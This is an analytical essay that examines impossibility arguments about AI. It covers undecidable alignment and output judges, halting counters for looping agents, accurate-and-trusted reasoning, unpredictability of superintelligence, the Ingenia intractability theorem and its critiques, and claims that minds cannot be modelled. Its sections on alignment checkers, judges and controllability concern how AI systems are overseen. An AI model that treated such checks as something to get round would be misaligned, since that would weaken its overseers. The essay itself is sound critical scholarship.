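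One proposal is to build only systems that are guaranteed to stop. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always finishes. If each input also has a fixed length of L bits, there are only 2ᴸ possible inputs. Alignment is decidable for these systems because a checker can run the network on every input, pass the outputs to the judge and report whether all of them were acceptable.

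Melo and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that making it decidable whether systems stop also makes their other properties decidable, "especially their alignment". This is false without the limit on input length. For any program M, one can write a new program that takes a whole number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs something harmful if M has stopped by then and "hello" otherwise. The new program always stops, and it is harmless for every n exactly if M never stops. A checker that could decide harmlessness for all programs that always stop would therefore solve the halting problem.

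So the number of inputs has to be finite, but it is still too large to check them all in practice. The paper suggests 2⁸⁰, about 10²⁴, as a tractable number of steps. Even if each check took a single step, this would cover inputs of only 80 bits, or ten characters of ordinary text. A prompt of a thousand characters has 8,000 bits and so about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible values. The paper acknowledges that its procedure is intractable in general, and mentions a method that should need fewer checks because it divides a network's inputs into regions where the network behaves linearly.

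Finite memory raises the same issue. A real computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it receives no new input and follows fixed rules, it must stop or repeat a state within 2ᵐ steps. The halting problem is therefore, strictly speaking, decidable for every real computer. Melo and colleagues reply that settling such questions about one computer takes a much larger computer, which needs an even larger one to check it. This limit on computing resources is weaker than Turing's limit, but it still matters to anyone who has to do the checking.

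Their other suggestion is to have the judge evaluate each output before the system releases it, which avoids checking every possible input. If the judge rejects an output, the system releases a harmless default instead. The combined system is aligned by construction, provided both the original system and the judge always finish. This guarantee depends on the quality of the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

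Chatbots finish because developers limit the length of their answers. That limit may no longer guarantee stopping when a chatbot runs in a loop as an agent. Melo and colleagues propose restoring the guarantee with a counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps, or with a penalty for running time that eventually exceeds any reward. Either could make an agent stop, although the penalty works only if the agent responds to it as intended. An agent that stops may still have acted unacceptably, and Melo and colleagues state explicitly that decidability is not a solution to alignment.

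*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version, has essentially the same argument, although only the later title refers to resolving the undecidability. Alignment remains undecidable for arbitrary programs, but people can prove that some programs are aligned in the authors' sense.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A checker that may answer "unknown" escapes the theorem about harm, but one may wonder whether it could still answer everything that people can. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that under certain definitions it couldn't. They consider an AI system, A, that either answers a question or outputs "don't know", and they define three properties:

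- A is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, however often it abstains.
- A is trusted by a group of people if everyone in the group assumes that A is accurate.
- A reasons at human level if, for every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution, there is some chance above zero that A solves it.

No system can have all three properties. The proof is easiest for a system that always finishes and uses no randomness. Write a program G that runs A on the question "does G stop?", loops forever if the answer is "yes", and stops otherwise. (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code.)

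1. A can't answer "yes", because G would then loop forever and A would be wrong.
2. A can't answer "no", because G would then stop and A would again be wrong.
3. So A, being accurate, outputs "don't know", and G stops.

Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps and conclude that G stops, so a person has a short proof of an answer that A can't give. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to finish, and to problems about planning and finding a path through a network.

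The theorem follows from the definitions, but the human proof assumes that A is accurate. Without that premise, one can prove only "if A is accurate, G stops", which a capable machine could also prove. The human's advantage comes from this assumption and doesn't show that humans reason better. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust in A to rest on tests, proofs or both. If it rests on tests, the conclusion that G stops is no more certain than the tests' evidence that A is accurate.

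People would fail the same standard. Suppose Alice never makes a false claim and her friend Bob trusts her. A machine displays the question "will this machine stop?" and waits a minute for Alice's answer. It runs forever if she says "yes" and stops otherwise. Alice can't correctly say "yes" within the minute, but Bob can work out that the machine will stop. By the definition above, Alice does not reason at human level. The formal theorem covers only programs, but this example suggests that the definition is stricter than what people ordinarily mean by reasoning at human level.

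The problem remains under some looser definitions. For example, it is always decidable whether a program stops within T steps, but Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not stop within T steps if A is accurate. People who trust A have a short proof of this, but A has to output "don't know" if it runs for slightly less than T steps. With more time, A can answer correctly because the T steps have already passed, so the result limits how quickly A can answer, not whether it can answer at all.

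They also replace perfect accuracy with a form of calibration. If A outputs "halts" with probability p, where p is above zero, the program must actually halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. They write a program that repeatedly runs A on the program's own code to estimate how often A outputs "halts". The program loops forever if the estimate is above half and halts if it is below. If A outputs "halts" 70 per cent of the time, the program almost always loops, although calibration requires it to halt at least 45 per cent of the time. If A outputs "halts" 30 per cent of the time, the program halts at least 99 per cent of the time, although calibration allows at most 55. If A outputs "halts" exactly half the time, the comparison rarely finishes, so the program rarely halts, although calibration requires it to halt at least 25 per cent of the time. A can stay calibrated only by never outputting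 "halts" for this program, which then halts with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

Other changes do remove the conflict, such as requiring A to be right only about nearly all programs and taking "human level" to mean doing at least as well as people on nearly all problems. A may then be wrong about G, or abstain, and still meet both requirements. The human proof also fails, because people who trust A only to be nearly always right can't assume that it is right about G, where one would expect a mistake. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result concerns worst cases and that an accurate, trusted system could solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add, correctly, that retraining A to handle G only creates a new system with a G of its own, but each new system could still be more capable than the last. An agent could abstain on questions about its own answers and still be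 superintelligent.

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose had used similar mathematics to argue for a much stronger conclusion, that no machine can match the human mind. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic and a mechanical list of axioms has a true sentence that it can't prove. Lucas and Penrose argue that humans can see that this sentence is true, so human mathematical insight can't be the output of any such system. But seeing that the sentence is true requires knowing that the system is consistent. If human reasoning were such a system, people would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent, and nobody knows that. Gottlob Frege built a system of logic on principles that seemed evident to him, but Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. Without assuming consistency, a person can prove only that the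 sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove this too. Panigrahy and Sharan report that objections to the argument go back to Turing, and they distinguish the argument from their own more restricted claim.

### Predicting each move and predicting the result

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that people can't precisely and consistently predict which actions a superintelligence will take, even if they know its ultimate goals. His proof is a short reductio:

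1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.

The move from the second step to the third fails. If a machine writes out each decision an hour before acting on it, a clerk who reads the file can predict every action, and could make the same decisions by copying them, without being as smart as the machine. Requiring the person to work out every decision without such help, and about as quickly as the machine, would repair the proof. It would then rule out a human who can do all the machine's thinking unaided, which is already close to the definition of superintelligence.

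Even the repaired proof rules out only predicting every decision. A person might still predict most decisions, or all the easy ones. Yampolskiy himself says that unpredictability in his sense allows statistical predictions that are better than chance.

Yampolskiy's examples come from games. The developers of Deep Blue, and of AlphaZero, which plays Go, did not know which move their program would make each turn, but they expected it to try to win, and it won. Someone playing a much stronger program can be confident of losing without being able to predict any of its moves. Yampolskiy quotes writers who call this "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. They say that as a program becomes more intelligent, people may become less sure of its exact actions but more sure of the result. He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks some features of a world with superintelligence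 would be predictable, partly from the values of whoever creates the superintelligence.

Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". His proof shows at most that nobody can name every action in advance. It doesn't follow that nobody can guarantee that the actions and their results will avoid harm, which is what his conclusion requires. A chess player may have no idea what a program will do next and still be certain that the move will be legal, because the program can choose only from a list of legal moves. Avoiding harm in the real world is far harder to define than legality in chess. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will provide a complete guarantee, but it isn't part of the proof.

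*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) similarly infers from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably, because they are expressive enough for the theorems to apply. If a computer can run any program, no procedure can answer certain questions about it for every possible input. But its behavior can still be predictable in a particular case. If it only runs a clock program, for example, people can predict what it will display at noon.

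In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on two senses of "impossible". The word can mean that a mathematical proof from stated axioms rules something out, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky says he had always used it in the second sense, while Yampolskiy wants to establish impossibility in the first. Yudkowsky also warns that calling a friendly AI impossible in theory is a claim about every possible mind design, so a single counterexample would refute it. None of the undecidability proofs rules out every design for a friendly AI, because each is consistent with particular programs being provably harmless.

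## A proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

Turing's proof needs an unlimited supply of programs and inputs, whereas a human conversation is always finite. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) uses this difference to show that undecidability can't rule out a program that talks like a person. He imagines a table that lists every possible history of a conversation with someone, along with what that person would say next. A program could take part in any conversation by looking up its replies. The table is finite because people exchange a limited amount of information before they make up their minds about each other, at most 10²⁰ bits by Aaronson's generous estimate. The program would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person or program and tries to tell which it is.

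The table would be enormous even for short conversations. If an exchange is 1,000 characters long and each character is one of 100 symbols, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible texts. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if one atom could store a whole entry, the table would require the atoms of 10¹⁹²⁰ such universes. The table is logically possible but physically impossible to build with only the matter in the observable universe.

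Any proof that computers can't hold human-like conversations must take account of time, memory or some other resource. In defending his argument from Gödel's theorem, Penrose replied that a computer might produce the right outputs by chance, without understanding. Aaronson answers that this reply gives up the search for something that people can visibly do and computers can't.

Aaronson thinks critics of AI can still coherently conjecture that a program that talks like a person would take astronomical resources to run, or that an efficient program exists but would take astronomical resources to find. He credits the second conjecture to the mathematician Gil Kalai. He sees little prospect of proving either, since mathematicians can't yet prove even much simpler conjectures of this kind.

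Thirteen years later, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) announced a proof of something close to the second version in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that AGI is possible in principle, but claim to prove that creating it is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They mainly argue against the claim, common at AI companies, that AGI is inevitable and will arrive soon. The Dutch-language IT news site Computable reported that there will never be enough computing power to create AGI through machine learning, and that van Rooij calls it "impossible".

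### What NP-hardness means

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps it takes is at most some polynomial in the size n of the problem, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A computer that performed a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to perform 2ⁿ steps.

P is the class of problems that some efficient method solves. NP is the class of problems for which some efficient method can check a proposed solution, even if finding a solution is hard. Large Sudoku puzzles are an example. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for solving every problem in NP.

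An NP-hardness proof shows that no efficient method can solve a problem if P and NP are different, which nearly all experts believe but nobody has proved. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues involves random sampling, so it needs a slightly stronger assumption, that efficient methods can't solve every problem in NP even if they make random choices. This assumption is also widely believed but unproven.

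Proofs that a problem is NP-hard usually work by reduction. They show that an efficient method for solving the problem would also give an efficient method for solving another problem already known to be NP-hard.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from records of human behaviour. Ingenia works under better conditions than any real engineer. The data are free of errors and bias, and Ingenia may use any existing or future learning method. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that human cognition is a form of computation, which some critics of AI, such as Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, deny. So at least one program does what Ingenia wants, and the difficulty is finding it or another that is good enough.

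Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and define it with the following symbols:

- s is a situation, written as a string of n bits, so n measures how complex situations can be.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, each written as a string of m bits.
- Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a human might display in situation s.
- D is the distribution from which Ingenia draws examples, each consisting of a situation and a behaviour.
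- A is the program that Ingenia is looking for, and A(s) is its behaviour in situation s.
- K is the maximum length of the program.
- ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat chance.
- δ(n) is the minimum probability with which Ingenia's method must find such a program.

Given K and a way of sampling from D, Ingenia has to find, with probability at least δ(n), a program A no longer than K for which

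Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction is the success rate of picking behaviours at random. If there are eight possible behaviours and humans might display two of them, random picks succeed 25 per cent of the time.

The margin ε(n) and the probability δ(n) can be very small, but for large n neither may fall below 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. If n is 100 and ε(n) is 1/n², for example, A only has to succeed 25.01 per cent of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues chose such a weak requirement because, they reason, if even this task is intractable, then so is the much harder task that real engineers face.

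### The reduction

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues describe as somewhat unnatural and without any special connection to human cognition. Each example in it consists of a string x of n bits and a label y, which is 0 or 1. One receives a way of sampling examples from some distribution, a number k, and a promise that one of two things is true:

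- Some efficient program of length at most k predicts the label correctly every time.
- No program of length at most k, efficient or not, does noticeably better than chance.

"Noticeably" has an exact meaning. For example, one may require that no program is right with probability above ½ + 1/2^√n. When n is 400, this bound exceeds one half by about one in a million.

The task is to say which of the two cases is true. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that this is NP-hard, even though the cases are so different. Labels that follow a hidden rule can look random to anyone who doesn't know the rule, much as an encrypted message does.

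The reduction to AI-by-Learning goes as follows:

1. Suppose some efficient method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and let K equal k.
3. Run M to get a program A, and test A on fresh examples. Do this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If a perfect program exists, each run of M has a probability of at least δ(n) of finding one that clearly beats chance. If δ(n) is 1/100, for example, the probability that a thousand runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000.
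5. If no program of length at most k does noticeably better than chance, then M can't find one either, so even the best score will be close to 50 per cent.
6. The best score therefore almost always shows which case is true. This gives an efficient method for Perfect-vs-Chance, which can't exist if the complexity assumption is true. So M can't exist either.

Van Rooij and colleagues call the result the Ingenia theorem. It allows the finished program A to be fast, since only the search for A is intractable, as in Kalai's version of the conjecture.

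### From the theorem to the next few decades

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built "within the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even like a single human capacity such as language or reasoning. They call existing systems "decoys". They argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by building one capacity at a time, because a tractable way to build the parts and combine them would be a tractable way to build the whole.

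But the theorem describes only how the work grows as n increases without limit, not how many steps are needed for any particular n. Aaronson points out that a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, although only the first is exponential. When n is a million, 1.00000001ⁿ is only about 1.01. To use the theorem to forecast progress over decades, one would need to know how large n is for the situations people face and how many steps learning takes at that size. Aaronson also doubts that it makes sense to extend the Turing test to arbitrarily long conversations, since humans can't hold them.

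Van Rooij and colleagues also support their conclusion with experiments in which AI systems that seem human in easy tests behave quite differently in stricter ones. These experiments are evidence about the systems tested, whether or not the theorem is relevant, but they are weaker evidence about later systems, some of which have made large gains on benchmarks.

In a separate argument against inevitability, they say that anyone who claims the search for AGI is bound to succeed must have a tractable procedure that provably finds it. Nobody has such a procedure, so nobody has shown that AGI is inevitable in this strict sense. But people often succeed without a guarantee, as some prospectors do when they find gold without a method that is certain to find it.

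### Two meanings of D

A more serious problem is that the proof uses D to mean two different things, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. In the description of Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour in different situations, but in the reduction it can be any distribution that an efficient program can sample from, including distributions that have nothing to do with people.

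This breaks the reduction at its fourth step. Suppose M learns human behaviour well but is useless on the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance. M then does everything Ingenia wants, but it won't find the perfect program when one exists, so nobody can use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the contradiction no longer follows.

According to Guerzhoy, the appendix with the full proof requires M to work "regardless of the distribution". With this requirement the reduction works, but the theorem then shows only that no efficient method can learn every rule that an efficient program can follow. Computer scientists have known this in rough form since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning. The theorem doesn't show that no efficient method can learn human behaviour.

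Guerzhoy adds a reductio. The proof uses no facts about humans, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs", and it would also show that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, is intractable. Yet in 2012 a neural network learned to do this well. Its five best guesses, out of 1,000 categories, included the right one about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for five random guesses.

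The same argument would imply that even very simple learning tasks are intractable. Guerzhoy gives the example of learning whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. A program only has to average the brightness of the pixels and compare the result with 128, and a learner can easily discover this rule. The example rules out the possibility, which Guerzhoy considers remote, that ImageNet is intractable and the engineers were lucky.

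Another odd result of the low bar in AI-by-Learning is that a trivial program may meet it. Suppose the behaviours are typed replies. Nearly all strings of characters are gibberish, so picking strings at random almost never produces a human-like reply. A one-line program that always answers "I don't know" might give a human-like reply in, say, 1% of situations. That is far above chance, so on a literal reading this program solves the problem for human conversation. In Perfect-vs-Chance, a program that always gives the same label may be right only half the time, which is no better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that existing AI systems don't meet even the theorem's low standard, but this is hard to believe if a program that only says "I don't know" meets it.

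*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the theorem, also published Guerzhoy's critique in 2026. In an article for psychologists that year, van Rooij again presents the intractability of AGI as established and says that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. The article's main text does not discuss Guerzhoy's objection.

### Hard problems with easy instances

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Given the usual assumption, no method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem efficiently, but particular instances may be easy. Guerzhoy's example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of statements can each be made true or false so that every condition on a list is true. The problem is NP-hard if the conditions can have three parts, as in "p or q or not r".

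If no condition has more than two parts, the problem is called 2-SAT and is easy. The condition "p or q" means that if either statement is false, the other must be true. A computer can follow chains of such implications. The conditions conflict exactly when the chains imply that some statement is false if it is true, and true if it is false. Checking this takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the length of the list. So the fact that satisfiability is NP-hard doesn't show that a particular list of conditions is hard.

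Guerzhoy sees the same gap in the argument about AI. Learning from arbitrary data is hard in the worst case, but human behaviour is one particular source of data, and it might be easy or hard to learn from. Guerzhoy acknowledges not having shown that it is easy.

The difficulty of an instance can also depend on the method used to solve it. Aaronson gives the example of placing 1,001 pigeons in 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon in each. Counting shows at once that this is impossible. If the problem is instead written as a long list of conditions for a satisfiability program, the programs Aaronson describes try one arrangement after another. Researchers have proved that, on such problems, large classes of algorithms take time that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.

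AI researchers have faced a similar result before. In 1987 David Chapman, then at MIT, published a study of programs that make plans without deciding the order of every step in advance. Checking such a plan requires finding out whether some fact, such as "the door is unlocked", will be true at a given point in every permitted order of the steps. Ten steps in no fixed order allow 3,628,800 sequences. Chapman proved that this check is NP-hard if an action's effects can depend on the situation. He and Philip Agre turned to programs that mostly react to their surroundings instead of planning ahead.

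Chapman's theorem is still true, but automatic planning went on to work in many applications. In May 1999, for example, a system with its own planner controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe during a test. Its designers needed plans for only one spacecraft, not an efficient method for every possible planning problem, and they could give the planner rules of thumb suited to that spacecraft. This shows why an NP-hardness result is weak evidence about what engineers can do in a particular domain, though it does not show that human behaviour is easy to learn.

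### What a repaired proof would have to show

A repaired proof would first need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. Guerzhoy stresses that human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for instance, and writers almost never produce random strings of letters. One could try to prove that human behaviour is still close enough to arbitrary for the reduction to work. Guerzhoy would find such a proof highly interesting, but the paper doesn't contain one.

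One could also look for a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms produce outputs that look random. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns a message into a short scrambled string. A learner that saw only messages and their hashes would be very unlikely to discover the rule.

But hardly anyone can compute such a function without pen and paper, and a record of the intermediate steps would make the rule easier to learn. The data might also include a computer program for the function, which would probably make learning it tractable. Without any such help, the task may be hard for an uninteresting reason. Nobody can predict the output of a person who encrypts each message with a new secret random key, but this has little to do with whether machines can be like people. The proof would need an example of human behaviour that is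 both hard to learn and relevant to that question.

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the examples equally well. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 will probably expect 8, although infinitely many rules continue the sequence differently. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no bias is best for every possible problem, but a bias can suit one kind of data very well. The network that learned ImageNet applied the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture, so it didn't have to learn to detect edges separately in each part.

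A proof that human behaviour is intractable to learn would have to rule out every bias, including those suited to that behaviour. Children seem to be a counterexample, since they learn to talk and act as people do within a few years. They may depend on biases that evolution produced, and unlike a learner limited to Ingenia's samples, they have bodies and can ask questions. Guerzhoy grants that engineers may never find the right bias for AGI, but knows of no proof that they can't.

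Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation*, goes further and questions the assumption that P and NP are different. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. If producing such organisms is intractable when P and NP differ, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event occurred. He finds it more reasonable to doubt the assumption than to believe in such an event.

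This dilemma applies to anyone who thinks that no physical process can efficiently produce human-level language users. It is less of a problem for the Ingenia theorem, because evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour and had about four billion years. Aaronson notes that nobody is close to calculating from first principles whether that is a reasonable time for a human brain to evolve. A simpler explanation than either half of the dilemma is that producing such organisms isn't intractable.

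Even a correct proof about human behaviour would support a forecast only if combined with an estimate of the resources required for situations of realistic size. It would also cover only programs that behave like humans and are built from samples of human behaviour. AlphaZero became far better at Go than any person by playing against itself, without copying human games. A superintelligent agent might likewise outperform people by behaving in ways that no human would.

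## The claim that minds cannot be modelled mathematically

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, goes much further than the Ingenia theorem. It argues that no machine will ever reach human-level intelligence, however people build it, because mathematics can't model the kind of system that produces intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends this argument against its critics but makes a concession that affects what it can establish.

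### The argument

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the book's argument in eight steps. The first five are the important ones:

1. Artificial intelligence applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
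4. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system in a way that predicts its behaviour.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine that is at least as intelligent as a human.

The other steps follow easily. If AGI is impossible, so is anything more intelligent, including a superintelligent agent.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Swiss university USI on a seminar about the book, gives some of their examples. Logic systems include the motion of the planets and a combustion engine, while complex systems include the climate, the stock market and every living organism. A complex system exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts can change what they do, and the range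 of states it can be in changes over time. People can model it for a limited purpose or a short period, as weather forecasters do, but Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can model its behaviour as a whole.

According to this argument, more computing power won't help if nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of the mind, because computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.

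### Non-ergodic processes

The formal part of the argument is about averages. A process is ergodic with respect to some quantity if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at all the cases at once. One die thrown 6,000 times averages about 3.5, and so do 6,000 dice thrown once each. A process is non-ergodic if these averages differ, or if the long-run average doesn't exist.

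Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, because

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05.

But a single player who keeps going will win about half the rounds. One win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical factor per round is √0.9, or about 0.949. In the long run, almost every player therefore loses about 5 per cent of their wealth per round.

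Suppose everyone starts with £100. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, although three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about £13,000, but the median player has about 50 pence. A few extremely lucky players account for nearly all of the average.

Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning. Training adjusts a program to make its average error on a set of examples small. Its error on new cases should be similar if they come from the same distribution as the examples. If the process that generates the cases is non-ergodic, they argue, new cases may come from a different distribution, and good results in training don't guarantee good results on them. They think that human intelligence and its environment are always non-ergodic, and that nobody can therefore ever collect an adequate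 sample.

However, the gamble shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model. The arithmetic above models it in a few lines. A program trained on records of many players could learn the two multipliers and apply them to sums of money that weren't in those records. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack the recurrent patterns a model needs. Their argument therefore depends on the lack of patterns, which doesn't follow from non-ergodicity.

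A program also loses any guarantee of doing well when the distribution changes, but it may still do well. People have no such guarantee in new situations either, yet Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation.

### What a neural network can represent

One reply to Landgrebe and Smith relies on the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. The theorem concerns neural networks with a single layer of units between input and output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs.

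Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and let ε be any tolerance above zero. The theorem implies that some network g of this kind satisfies

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε

for every input x in the range. The fixed curve can be any continuous curve that isn't a polynomial.

In the simplest case, with one input, a very steep S-shaped curve is nearly a step. Subtracting a second step slightly further to the right leaves a narrow bump. Adding together enough of these bumps, with the right heights, approximates any continuous curve as closely as one likes. So if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can represent it.

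Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training on finite data will find it. They also object that the theorem assumes a fixed range of inputs and a stable function to approximate, whereas complex systems keep changing.

The objection about training is correct, because a network, like Aaronson's table of conversations, can exist mathematically even if no one can produce it. The objection about stability is weaker. A person may answer the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, but a fixed function can still describe this behaviour if it takes the person's whole history as input, just as Aaronson's table uses the whole conversation so far. That function would be much larger than one that takes only the question.

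### Simulating the brain's physics

Another reply starts from physics. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle about physical systems, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. It holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every physical system that can be realised by finite means. Deutsch showed that an ordinary Turing machine can't simulate quantum systems in his strict sense, so he described a universal quantum computer that could.

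The argument for AGI then goes as follows:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how its state changes. In quantum mechanics, the state of a closed system after time t is its initial state transformed by U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy and interactions.
3. By the principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change as precisely as anyone wants. So nothing rules out simulating a brain in principle.

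Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture and not a theorem. They add that the simulation would require H and the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and would have to include the environment, with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a model or could measure the initial state. They also say that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment.

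The point about predicting the environment is weak, because a person also lives through only one course of events and can't predict an open environment. A simulation that could do everything the simulated person can do would be human-level AI even if it couldn't forecast the stock market. The point about H and the initial state is a strong reason not to expect anyone to build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle, but it concerns what people can find out rather than what a computer can do.

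### What kind of impossibility this is

Landgrebe and Smith accept this distinction. They "do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known". They claim that people cannot obtain the equations, parameters and initial conditions, a problem they call "in-practice unobtainability". They are also materialists, so they don't think the mind contains anything non-physical that a machine would lack.

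Yet they call AGI mathematically impossible. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, the book defines mathematical impossibility as the lack of a solution to a mathematically specified problem "for a priori reasons of mathematics". The book gives the halting problem as an example and also compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

Neither comparison fits. Turing's proof is a reductio, but Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction from the assumption that AGI exists. A perpetual motion machine conflicts with the laws of thermodynamics. Landgrebe and Smith also appeal to thermodynamics, but none of its laws rules out modelling an organism in the way that the first law rules out creating energy.

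If the dynamics of a mind may be computable once known, then proponents of this claim have not shown that a machine that computes them is logically or nomologically impossible. They deny only that people could ever make one. This is a claim of technological impossibility that covers every method, any budget and all future time. To prove it, they would have to rule out methods that nobody has thought of yet. Wantzel could rule out such methods for trisecting an arbitrary angle because he had limited the tools in advance to a compass and straightedge.

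### Known and future mathematics

Rapaport makes a similar point about the fourth premise. The premise can mean that no currently known method can model complex systems, or that no method ever could. The conclusion requires the stronger claim, but he thinks the book supports only the weaker one. He notes that Landgrebe and Smith often write about "any known type" of mathematical model, or about "existing" mathematics.

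Landgrebe and Smith expect mathematicians to discover new types of models, but say that modelling complex systems would take a greater advance than the invention of calculus. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as leaders in the field who have ruled this out. Rapaport replies that this is an appeal to authority, and that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, although their descendants invented it. However, his example is not evidence that this particular advance will come.

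Landgrebe and Smith's best answer is that the obstacle is what mathematics can describe, not its present state. Mathematical models capture regularities, and complex systems also behave irregularly. They don't think people can create mathematics that models such systems as a whole, whether by writing the equations themselves or by using optimisation to produce enormous models such as today's language models. If this limit were established, it would apply to future methods too.

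Landgrebe and Smith give no proof that minds cannot be modelled mathematically. Without a proof, their claim is a forecast of what mathematicians and engineers will do over all future time. By their own account, nobody can reliably predict the behaviour of complex systems such as human minds and societies that far ahead. They also concede that language models get syntax mostly right, so programs can learn at least some of the regularities in human behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that the rest of intelligence has too few regularities for a program to learn.

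### Whether a machine has to copy a brain

Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith demand a perfect model. In discussing self-driving cars, for example, they say people need the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport thinks it would be enough for the cars to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. The book's examples of machine failure include missing a pun and responding badly to an emergency, but people fail in these ways too.

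It is not entirely fair to say that Landgrebe and Smith require models to be perfect. They deny this, and as Simon (2024) explains in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, their book counts a model as adequate if its deviations from reality don't matter for its purpose. They say that nobody knows how to model, at any level of exactness, even a parrot that solves a new problem without trial and error.

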